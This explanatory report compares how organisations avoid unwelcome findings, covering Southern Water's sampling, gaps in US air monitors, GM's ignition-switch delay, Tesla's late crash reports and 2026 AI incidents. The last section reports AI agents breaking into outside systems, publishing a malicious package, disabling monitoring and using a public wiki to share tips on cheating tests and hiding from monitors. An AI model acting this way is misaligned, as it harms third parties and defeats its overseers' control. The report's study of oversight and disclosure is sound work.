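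Wright had argued in the High Court that the Agency could not bring such a case. The court held that the Agency may prosecute any offence sufficiently connected to its functions, not only environmental ones, as Peters & Peters' *Southern Water faces Environmental Agency criminal proceedings* (2026) explains. According to the same summary, the prosecution puts the avoided penalties at about £45 million, based on the company's own assessment, and contends that the true figure may be higher.

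Wright's solicitor told Sky News that he denies all wrongdoing (*Ex-CEO of Southern Water among four charged with conspiracy to defraud*, 2026). In a version of that report carried by the radio station Vibe 107.6, Southern Water said that its own investigation had uncovered the failures and that it had reported them to regulators as soon as it identified them. According to Ofwat, the company found the emails while answering Ofwat's demand for documents.

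Southern Water does not dispute that staff deliberately created no-flow events, but the courts must decide whether anyone committed a crime. The case is separate from the record £90 million fine the company received in 2021 for nearly 7,000 illegal sewage discharges.

### The end of self-monitoring in England

The government committed in summer 2025 to ending operator self-monitoring. Even the companies' trade body, Water UK, wanted this, and its *Monitoring and Operator Self-Monitoring* argues that the public has no faith in the system, whatever its efficiencies. The government repeated the promise when it published its white paper, Defra's *A new vision for water* (2026), in January 2026. A ministerial statement that day, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th January 2026* (2026), promised "open monitoring", with data publicly available in near real time.

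Self-monitoring was still in use in July 2026, but under stricter rules. If a sampler finds no flow, the company must now reschedule the sample. The Environment Agency also sends staff to shadow company samplers and has begun taking its own samples to compare with company results.

Continuous public data would leave companies no sampling date to predict, but it depends on working instruments. By January 2019, Southern Water had found 991 problems that could put its works in breach of their permits, 182 of them with monitoring equipment. Johnson (2026), in *Environment Agency v. Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks*, describes a sewage incident at Margate in July 2019 in which the alarm system failed to alert the control centre. A broken alarm may result from neglect rather than strategic ignorance, but if regulators assume nothing is wrong when a broken instrument reports nothing,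 companies have little reason to repair it.

### Gaps in American air-pollution records

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on air pollution, and state and local agencies run the monitors used to check whether each county meets them. A county that exceeds the limits must impose costly controls on its factories. Each monitor may normally miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days when it judges compliance.

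This can change a county's result. Suppose the level of fine particles is 13 micrograms per cubic metre on 80 days of a quarter and 40 on the other ten. The true average is 16, above the annual limit of 15 that applied in the period studied. If the agency misses the ten bad days, the recorded average is 13, even though the monitor has readings for 89% of the days. If every quarter looks like this, the county appears to comply.

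Many of these agencies also forecast air quality, so they know when bad days are likely. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, used the dates of public pollution alerts to look for strategic shutdowns. Local governments issue these alerts when they expect high pollution. If monitors fail at random, they should miss no more readings around alerts than at other times.

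The study began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey. In September 2013, traffic jams built up nearby after two lanes to the George Washington Bridge were closed for five days as political retribution. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, which makes it harder to explain as a response to the traffic.

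Mu and her co-authors did not try to settle the cause of that gap. They examined 21 alerts in Jersey City between 2007 and 2014, using the monitor's capture rate, which is the share of scheduled days with a reading. Their test statistic was

*T* = (average capture rate from 3 days before an alert to 3 days after) − (average capture rate from 11 to 30 days before and after)

The capture rate was normally 88%, but 10.1 percentage points lower in the week around an alert. It fell by 28.6 points on the alert day and the day before. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these trials produced a value of *T* as extreme as the actual value.

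They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. At the usual 5% threshold, 11.7% of the monitors, or about 159, showed a significant change in missed readings around alerts. Chance alone would produce about 68. Flukes should include as many monitors that missed fewer readings as monitors that missed more, but the excess came from those that missed more. Many of the flagged monitors could still be flukes, so this result alone is not enough to accuse any particular agency.

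Fourteen metropolitan areas had 60% of the flagged monitors. One was Phoenix, where the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but few flagged ones. Within the same state, monitors in counties that were breaking the federal limits were 64% more likely to be flagged than monitors in other counties. That fits the incentive, since those counties had the most to gain from cleaner records.

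The researchers also estimated what the monitors would have recorded on the missing days, once from neighbouring monitors and once from a model that uses satellite data. From the neighbouring monitors, they estimated that 23% of the missing days at flagged monitors would have been above 15 micrograms and 2.7% above the daily limit of 35. At other monitors, pollution on missing days was much like pollution on recorded days. The satellite-based estimates showed the same pattern.

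Mu and colleagues estimate that about 7.6 avoidable deaths a year occur for each flagged monitor, because a county that appears to comply escapes controls that would have cleaned its air. This figure is rough because it is the product of several estimates, one of which is only a correlation between recorded bad-air days and later federal action.

### Innocent explanations for the gaps

Because bad weather might both break monitors and trap pollution, the researchers trained several machine-learning models to predict missing readings from the weather. None did better than always guessing that the reading would be there. Heavy pollution is unlikely to overwhelm the equipment, because approved monitors for fine particles can measure at least 200 micrograms per cubic meter, and more than 99% of daily readings were below 100.

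Failed quality checks can also create gaps, but they usually remove long stretches of data rather than a few days around an alert. The missing readings could also have affected the alerts, since forecasts use data from monitors, but missing high readings would make alerts less likely, which is the opposite of the pattern in the data.

EPA officials gave the researchers a more generous explanation, that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an expected pollution episode. The statistics cannot rule this out, and agencies in polluted counties might have more reason to do it. But a monitor serviced to prepare for an episode should be working when the episode arrives, and in Jersey City the largest drop in the number of readings included the alert day. Dated maintenance logs would be better evidence than either argument. Missing readings on the most polluted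 days make the air look cleaner than it is, whatever the reason they are missing.

The evidence against Southern Water is much stronger than the evidence against the American air agencies. It includes emails in which staff planned no-flow events, and the company accepts that they happened. The air study found too many gaps on suspicious dates, but no order to switch off a monitor. The motives also differ. A public agency makes no profit from a clean record, though its area avoids expensive controls. The EPA officials said they worried less about governments than about companies, which may make gaps in government data easier to overlook.

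### Advance notice and missing data

In both cases, people could predict when a reading was likely to be bad, and a missing reading did them no harm. Mu and colleagues use a simple model to show that an agency reports every day only if the penalty for its first missing reading is at least the cost of taking a reading plus the penalty for one more recorded violation. The EPA normally imposed no penalty until a monitor had missed a quarter of its readings. In England a missing sample was even more attractive, because it counted as a pass.

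| What the regulator does with a missing reading | Example | Effect of avoiding a bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a pass | English self-monitoring before the change | Turns an expected failure into a pass |
| Leaves it out | American air-quality monitoring | Makes the average look better |
| Requires another sample | English self-monitoring now | Delays the result |
| Estimates it from other data | Proposal by Mu and colleagues | Brings little benefit if the estimate is good |
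| Assumes a very high value | American Acid Rain Program | Can make the record look worse |

The Acid Rain Program limits sulphur dioxide from power stations. If a station captures less than 90% of its hourly readings, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. This is harsh on a station whose equipment has genuinely broken down, but compliance has been almost perfect.

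Stricter treatment of missing data does not solve the problem of advance notice, which can make even a complete record misleading. Some American monitors take a reading only every sixth day, on dates the EPA announces beforehand. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to reduce pollution temporarily.

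Having outside firms run the monitors may not be enough either. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines a reform in China that did this. The firms became more likely to win other contracts from the local governments whose air they measured. After they won such contracts, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite measurements did not change. Assigning auditors at random can weaken such ties, but a regulator still needs unannounced checks and a rule that a missing reading never counts as a pass.

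## Vehicle safety: General Motors' ignition switches and crashes of automated cars

Southern Water avoided bad results by leaving nothing to sample. An American carmaker can hold complaints and test results and still put off a report, because its duty to report starts only when it decides that they show a safety defect. General Motors (GM) took about ten years to decide that a faulty ignition switch was a safety defect, and by then people had died. For crashes of cars with automated driving, however, the regulator has since 2021 started the reporting deadline when the company hears of the crash.

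### Five working days from a decision

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), its settlement with GM, sets out the rule that a carmaker must notify NHTSA and the cars' owners if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. NHTSA must receive the notice within five working days of that decision.

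The five-day limit dates back to at least 1971, when a letter from Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, replied to the truck maker International Harvester, which wanted fifteen days. When the five days start matters more than their number, because the rule sets no deadline for deciding whether a defect exists. The American rules for nuclear suppliers, by contrast, limit the time for evaluating a possible defect.

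Suppose a carmaker has 40 complaints that an engine cuts out on the road. It could call this a safety defect in March and report it the same week. Or it could commission a study, learn in June that the cause is unclear, send the matter to a committee in September and wait until the new year for a cost estimate. Each step may be sensible, since a good engineer wants to know the cause before proposing a repair. But as long as the steps continue, the company can say it has not decided whether there is a defect and so owes no report.

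Under this formal-determination trigger, a carmaker can hold as many meetings as it likes, provided that none of them reaches a conclusion.

### A switch that turned too easily

In the late 1990s GM patented an ignition switch that was supposed to be cheaper and less likely to fail, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, the switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" or "off" while the car was being driven, especially if the driver had a heavy key ring or the car hit something. The engine then lost power, the steering and brakes lost power assistance, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

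After the 2014 recall, GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. Automotive Fleet reports that his team interviewed more than 230 people and gathered over 41 million documents. Valukas also chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM, which is a reason for some caution about his conclusions.

In November 2004, GM engineers took possible solutions for the ignition switch to two committees, but nothing happened, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that one of the committees, VAPIR, deliberately included engineers from different vehicle systems so that they could recognise when a fault in one part affected another. The loose ignition switch was such a fault because it could disable the airbags.

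Later inquiries did no better. According to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014), one safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park. A car park has few of the jolts that could move the switch, so a clean result there was weak evidence that the switch was safe. A long engineering investigation ended only in late 2013. According to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*, Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not establish who, if anyone, was supposed to decide.

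Employees had names for this behaviour. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at one another. Both phrases became famous, but *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a commentary by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, points out that the report offered no evidence that the habits were widespread.

### The last two meetings

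By December 2013 one GM committee was ready to recommend a recall to the executive committee that made the final decision. The executives met on 17 December but did not agree to report the defect until their next meeting, on 31 January 2014, according to a statement by NHTSA (2014).

GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, exactly five working days after its committee's decision. If the duty to report began with that decision, GM met the deadline. Yet GM admitted in the consent order that it had missed the deadline. The order does not give the date on which the five days should have started, but the admission only makes sense if the duty began before the committee's decision.

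The first notice covered 619,122 cars. GM added 748,024 on 25 February and 823,788 on 28 March, mostly because other models used the same switch or might have received it during a repair. These additions brought the American recall to 2,190,934 vehicles. By June, GM's own early count was 13 deaths and 54 crashes linked to the switches, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014).

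### Words to avoid

GM also controlled how its staff described the fault. A draft service bulletin warned that the cars could "stall", but the version GM sent to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005 left the word out, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). Valukas found that employees routinely avoided words that might attract the regulator's attention.

In January 2008, a training session for GM engineers included a list of "judgment words" to keep out of reports and presentations. NHTSA attached the slides to the consent order. Some entries are comic, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also includes "defect", "safety", "safety related", "failure" and "serious". Engineers were told to write that something "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective.

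Part of this advice is defensible. The slides tell engineers to record the length of a crack instead of calling the part flawed, and the length is more useful to whoever has to fix it. They also tell staff to make sure any risk they identify gets dealt with. A GM spokesman told Fox Business, in *GM to engineers*, that the company's culture had changed since 2008 and that GM now encouraged employees to talk about safety.

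However, the law requires a carmaker to report safety-related defects. If engineers may not write "safety" or "defect", no document will show that anyone made the decision that starts the five-day reporting period, and a manager who reads only the reports may never see that a decision is needed. Aerossurance, citing Valukas's report, notes that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings.

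One of the GM trainers' slides quotes a 1999 memorandum by a DaimlerChrysler safety manager as an example of what not to write. NHTSA wanted a survey to find out why some vehicles slipped from park into reverse. The manager listed as a "significant risk" that the survey could lend credence to "a hypothesis we have long ignored". A company is unlikely to state strategic ignorance more plainly in writing. The slide does not address whether DaimlerChrysler should have done the survey.

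### Ignorance, concealment or incompetence?

Fifteen people lost their jobs or otherwise left over the affair, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for lower costs. Valukas also concluded that Barra and other top executives had not known about the switch until December 2013. Laura Christian, whose daughter died in a Cobalt, told MPR News that she still wondered whether they had known earlier.

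NHTSA was harsher, saying that GM's investigators and lawyers had known about the defect and that the company had not acted. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to a defence against criminal charges. It complained that he had left out documents showing that senior managers already considered stalling a safety defect.

If NHTSA and the consumer group are right, GM had the facts and failed to classify them, which is closer to concealment than to ignorance. According to Valukas, the facts were scattered among people who did not put them together. The evidence of deliberate avoidance is stronger for the wording of documents than for the engineering, because someone removed "stall" from the bulletin, whereas the weak test in a car park may just have been done badly. The company benefits from the five-day rule in either case, because a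 committee's incompetence delays the duty to report as effectively as deliberate avoidance does.

### A penalty of $16 a car

GM agreed to pay $35 million for its late notice, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations and about $16 for each of the 2.19 million vehicles. Without that cap, the basic penalty of up to $7,000 per vehicle could have totaled about $15.3 billion. GM also had to pay $7,000 a day for answering NHTSA's questions late, and the settlement did not protect it from criminal charges.

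A rough comparison with the cost of a recall shows that a maker thinking only about the regulator's capped fine had little reason to hurry. The 2008 slides give the cost of two small repairs to the trim inside car roofs, $2.0 million for 67,000 cars and $8.9 million for 122,000 cars, or about $30 and $73 a car. At those prices, repairing 2.19 million cars would cost between $65 million and $160 million. If the recall cost is *R* and the $35 million fine is *F* in the decision rule above, silence is cheaper when the chance of discovery is below 65% at the lower price and 82% at the higher one. This estimate leaves out lawsuits and all other costs, and replacing an ignition switch may not cost the same as repairing roof trim.

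Parts of the order apply before GM reaches a decision. GM may no longer delay a recall meeting just because it has not yet found the precise cause of a defect or a way to repair it. For one year, it also had to send NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering, even if they had not reached a conclusion. These terms bound only GM, so other carmakers could still wait for a precise cause, subject to court rulings.

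### The court's answer in 1983

The courts had considered this excuse thirty years earlier, in a case against GM. The government alleged that GM knew the brakes on 1.1 million of its 1980 "X-cars" could lock the rear wheels too early, and that it had neither notified NHTSA and its customers nor repaired the cars properly. GM asked the court to dismiss most of the case.

It argued that a court could enforce the law only after NHTSA had finished an investigation and ordered a recall, which the agency had not done. It also argued that the statute required notice only after a manufacturer had actually determined that a safety defect existed. On this reading, no law obliged a manufacturer to make that determination.

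In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both. A manufacturer has to report and repair known safety defects whether or not NHTSA has ordered it to. The judge wrote that, given that duty, it would make no sense to let a manufacturer escape by "declining, however innocently, to reach its own conclusion" about whether a defect affected safety.

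The government had also argued that no determination was necessary if GM knew of a defect that could make a driver lose control, because an appeal court had previously treated such defects as safety-related as a matter of law. The judge also allowed this claim to proceed. A similar argument would have been awkward for GM in the Cobalt case, because a car becomes harder to steer and stop when its engine cuts out at speed.

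### Why the ruling did not prevent the later case

The words "however innocently" make the ruling broad, because the government does not have to prove that a manufacturer delayed on purpose. Even so, the ruling had several weaknesses as a deterrent.

A single trial judge made the ruling at the start of a case, when the court had to assume the government's allegations were true. Other judges did not have to follow it. The government still had to prove the allegations, which took longer, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit did not rule on the dispute until more than four years later, in *United States v. General Motors* (1988).

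The ruling also assumed that the manufacturer knew of the defect. It prevented a manufacturer that knew something was wrong with its cars from declining to call it a safety matter. It did not impose a duty to investigate complaints in the first place, so it did not extend to constructive knowledge. GM's engineers knew that the Cobalt's switch turned too easily, but for years they could say that they were still working out how this affected the car.

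A third difficulty was detection. NHTSA opened its inquiry into GM's delay on 26 February 2014, 19 days after GM itself reported the defect. A court can punish a company for refusing to reach a conclusion only after someone outside the company suspects there was one to reach.

NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) required makers to report information that might point to a defect, even if they had not determined that one existed. The Center for Auto Safety says that GM's reports of deaths and injuries revealed the switch problem as early as 2004. If so, nobody acted on the early warnings for almost ten years before the recall. The early-warning rule also has a gap, because NHTSA's *49 CFR Part 579* only requires a company to review the systems where it normally keeps such information, not to collect anything new.

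### A deadline that starts with news of a crash

NHTSA took a different approach to automated driving in June 2021, when it ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes whether or not anyone thought the vehicle was defective. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced that order within two months, and the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) followed. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

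The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed together but require the driver to keep paying attention. A crash may be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, or if the driver tried to switch the system on and failed.

Companies must report a crash within five calendar days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report most of the minor crashes involving these systems by the 15th of the following month.

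The time to report runs from "notice", which the order defines as information from any source and in any form, whether or not the company has checked it. This includes data sent by the car, a customer's complaint, a news report or a lawsuit. If a manufacturer reads in the newspaper on a Monday that one of its cars hit a cyclist while driver assistance was on, it must report the crash by Saturday, even if it doubts the story and has not examined the car.

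| | Safety defects | Crashes under the standing order |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the deadline | The maker decides that a defect affects safety | The company receives information about a crash, verified or not |
| Time allowed | Five working days | Five calendar days for serious crashes |
| How a company could put it off | Reach no conclusion | Receive no information |
| Maximum penalty for a related series | $35 million in 2014 | About $139 million |

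Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a committee cannot postpone a company's notice of a crash. But the order does not require companies to look for crashes. Once they have filed a first report, they have to update it only if new information reaches them, and NHTSA says expressly that they need not take steps to find out more.

The 2025 version also removed a small safeguard. Earlier versions required a company to file a report every month, even if it had nothing new to add. Now a company with no crash to report files no monthly report, so it no longer has to state that it had nothing to report.

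### More data, more reported crashes

Some cars transmit data to the manufacturer moments after a crash. Others transmit little or nothing, and the manufacturer may hear of a crash weeks later, if at all, from an owner who may not mention that driver assistance was on. The number of crashes a company reports therefore depends on how much crash data its cars transmit.

Two hypothetical carmakers have customers who drive the same number of cars the same distance. Maker A's cars send crash data automatically, while Maker B relies on its customers to report crashes.

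| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that meet the order's criteria | 100 | 150 |
| Crashes the maker hears about | 95 | 40 |
| Crashes where it learns that driver assistance was on | 95 | 15 |
| Reports to NHTSA | 95 | 15 |

Maker B has 50% more crashes than Maker A but files less than a sixth as many reports, even though both have obeyed the order. A newspaper that ranked them by number of reports would wrongly list Maker A as the more dangerous.

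NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data, warns readers to "use caution" when comparing companies, since a company with better data may know of more crashes and so file more reports. Companies also do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone. A company with a large fleet could have many reports despite a good safety record.

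The warning is sound, but the problem it describes also gives makers an incentive not to add data links to their cars. A maker that adds one will have more crashes to report and will look worse in the headlines than a rival without one. Still, the data help engineers improve the software, a benefit that the decision rule counts as part of *D*, and an operator of driverless cars can hardly manage without a data link. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems usually have good sensors and data links, so the problem mainly concerns Level 2 systems in privately owned cars.

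The order lets manufacturers choose whether to include the data link. A manufacturer may leave it out to save money, to protect customers' privacy or to avoid knowing about crashes, and the number of reports is not enough to tell these motives apart. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, submitted on the extension of the scheme, called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work, but such reporting can only be as complete as the information that companies choose to receive.

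### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla had followed the order, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). The agency had found numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes they described. The version of the order then in force required Tesla to submit most of these reports within one or five days of receiving notice of the crash.

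Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others one at a time. According to NHTSA's opening summary (2025), Tesla said the delays came from a problem with its data collection, which it had since fixed. Shepardson (2025) reports in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* that the agency wanted to establish the cause and extent of the delays and check the remedy. In October, NHTSA formally demanded information from the company in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

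Whether Tesla's reports were late depends largely on where the data were during those months. If a fault stopped the cars from sending them and Tesla didn't hear of the crashes from anyone else, it had no notice, and its reports may have been on time. If the data had reached Tesla's computers but nobody had read them, Tesla would find it hard to deny notice, because the order counts information a company has received in any form, including electronic reports from vehicles. If staff had read the data and held back the reports, that would be concealment. Filing the reports in a batch is consistent with either a technical fault that was later repaired or a backlog of unread records.

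The order allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. A single report filed 180 days late could cost about $5 million, and 28 such reports would reach the maximum. The inquiry was still open at the end of April 2026, eight months after it began, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

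## AI developers in 2026: incidents found by going back through the records

Whether Tesla reported its crashes late depends partly on whether it held data that nobody had read. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, faced a similar question in 2026. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and can store a transcript of every step, including the reasoning the model writes out. If nobody notices an incident at the time, the evidence may remain unread in the transcripts for months.

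A retrospective review is a search of stored records for past incidents. In 2026 these reviews found cases in which AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. They established fairly well what had happened and when, but showed much less about why nobody had looked sooner.

### The breach that prompted the searches

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. These agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

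*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) takes its timeline from OpenAI's report. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

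The enquiry of 17 July is fairly good evidence against concealment, at least up to that point. A company that knew it was responsible would have had little reason to ask the victim about the damage. However, the enquiry is evidence only of what the staff who made it knew.

There is stronger evidence that OpenAI was not looking. The company conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The admission does not explain why the company went without this monitoring, and the reason could have been haste, cost or reluctance to learn what it might find.

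A later incident suggests that OpenAI could have had better monitoring earlier. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training contacted an outside service it should not have been able to use. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. An automatic shut-off then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it. In July, OpenAI had taken about a week to learn of a much larger incident, though the two differ too much for an exact comparison. If two months were enough to make such a difference, the earlier weakness probably had more to do with priorities than with missing technology.

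That may not stay true, because a developer that wants to look for incidents may lack the means. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

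### Anthropic searches 141,006 test runs

Anthropic started searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the three incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face breach |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
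| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the affected organisations and its testing partner |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Their exercise was to find a secret hidden on a simulated network, and their instructions said they had no internet connection. They did have one, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

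Four of the six runs affected the same company, where a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before an automatic check removed it. In the remaining run, a model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had not noticed either, although the transcripts contained plain signs. In all four runs against the first company, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

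Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed the six runs, which were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An employee who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance. Anthropic found them because it knew to look for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have had no connection. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day.

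In the decision rule above, the cost of looking, *c*, was therefore small once somebody had the right question. Anthropic had the transcripts and could search them in a day, whereas South Sudan lacked the money for contact tracing. But Anthropic may not have thought to look, because it had told its models that they were offline and believed this itself, so it had no obvious reason to search for proof that they were not.

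Anthropic's conduct after the discovery is strong evidence against concealment. The victims did not know what had happened and outsiders were unlikely to find out, but Anthropic told the victims within three days and the public within six.

Anthropic's motives during the previous three months are harder to judge, because OpenAI's disclosure did more than show Anthropic what could go wrong. It also made confessing less damaging, since another company had already taken the worst of the publicity, and made silence riskier, since people outside the companies were now looking for similar cases. A developer would have searched on 23 July whether it was honest and had just learned of a new danger or was calculating and had just revised its estimate of *q*.

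Showing strategic ignorance would require evidence that somebody at Anthropic had avoided a search for fear of the result, such as a rejected proposal to check the transcripts. The public record contains no such evidence, but most of that record is Anthropic's own account, and a company would be unlikely to volunteer such a detail. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which METR would have access to all the transcripts.

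The number of known cases has since grown. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study by two Georgetown University researchers, lists four incidents at Anthropic.

### The German wiki

Outside researchers reported OpenAI's next public case. On 4 September 2026 a group known as the Nightingale collective reported that AI agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming site that anyone can edit, as a message board. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, swapping tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors, and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

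The agents' posts began on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed them on 2 June and started deleting what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison (2026) gives this timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

The researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after the site had visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had found the messages and shut the agents down. If they were right, OpenAI had a warning three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that agents were using the internet to coordinate. But the activity may have stopped because a training run finished. The July edits are hard to reconcile with a complete shutdown, although they were on a different subject and may have come from other agents.

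Reuters gave a later date for the discovery, citing two people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. That would put the discovery in the summer, possibly after the breach. In both accounts, OpenAI knew about the incident before the public did, but it confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report and did not say when it had found out.

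#### Misalignment or a security incident?

OpenAI attributed its silence about the wiki episode to how it had classified it. Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, said that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, as a research question and reported it in research publications, including the documents it issues with new models. It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and promptly notified the victim and the public. It considered the wiki episode to be misalignment similar to cases it had already published.

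This argument has some merit. Developers had no common standard for which misbehaviour to disclose, and OpenAI had published early examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways. If a developer announced every odd result from hundreds of thousands of test runs, the important ones would be harder to notice.

The explanation works less well for an event that reached somebody else's website. A wiki owner who reads a research paper about a type of behaviour does not learn from it that his own site has been affected, and no reader learns how often the behaviour occurs, since later cases are by definition similar to the first. The moderator of DseWiki spent part of June deleting messages without knowing where they came from.

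GM's engineers knew the facts about a faulty switch but did not call the fault a safety defect. OpenAI, by its own account, similarly knew the facts about the wiki but did not call them a security incident. At both companies, whether a report followed depended on the label chosen. OpenAI's staff may have believed their label was correct, in which case misclassification is the fairest description. If they chose it to avoid a report, it was concealment.

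#### The reported pressure to stay quiet

According to Nolan's summary of the Reuters report, unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki, which would be concealment. Reuters also reported, citing four people, that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. Refusing to widen an investigation is a way of not looking, and if the lawyers resisted because they feared what it would uncover, it was strategic ignorance in the full sense. Of the AI cases of 2026, this is the closest to U.S. Bank's decision to end its tests.

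OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison points out that this denial covers only the legal team, not what executives or other colleagues may have said. But the accusers are all anonymous and no internal document has become public, whereas U.S. Bank's regulators had the minutes and an admission.

Willison also doubts that a cover-up would have made sense, since the evidence was on public websites. Yet it had been there since May, including the account names, and nobody outside OpenAI had connected it to the company. The Nightingale researchers found it because the Hugging Face attack had led them to search the web for traces of other agents. Until somebody did such a search, outsiders were unlikely to detect it.

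On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also sent it an incident report about the wiki. EU law may have required the report, though American law did not. The Commission would not say when it received the report. If it was before 4 September, OpenAI was reporting to a regulator while withholding the episode from the public. If it was later, the company may have been reacting to the press. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

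### A disclosure framework and its first six cases

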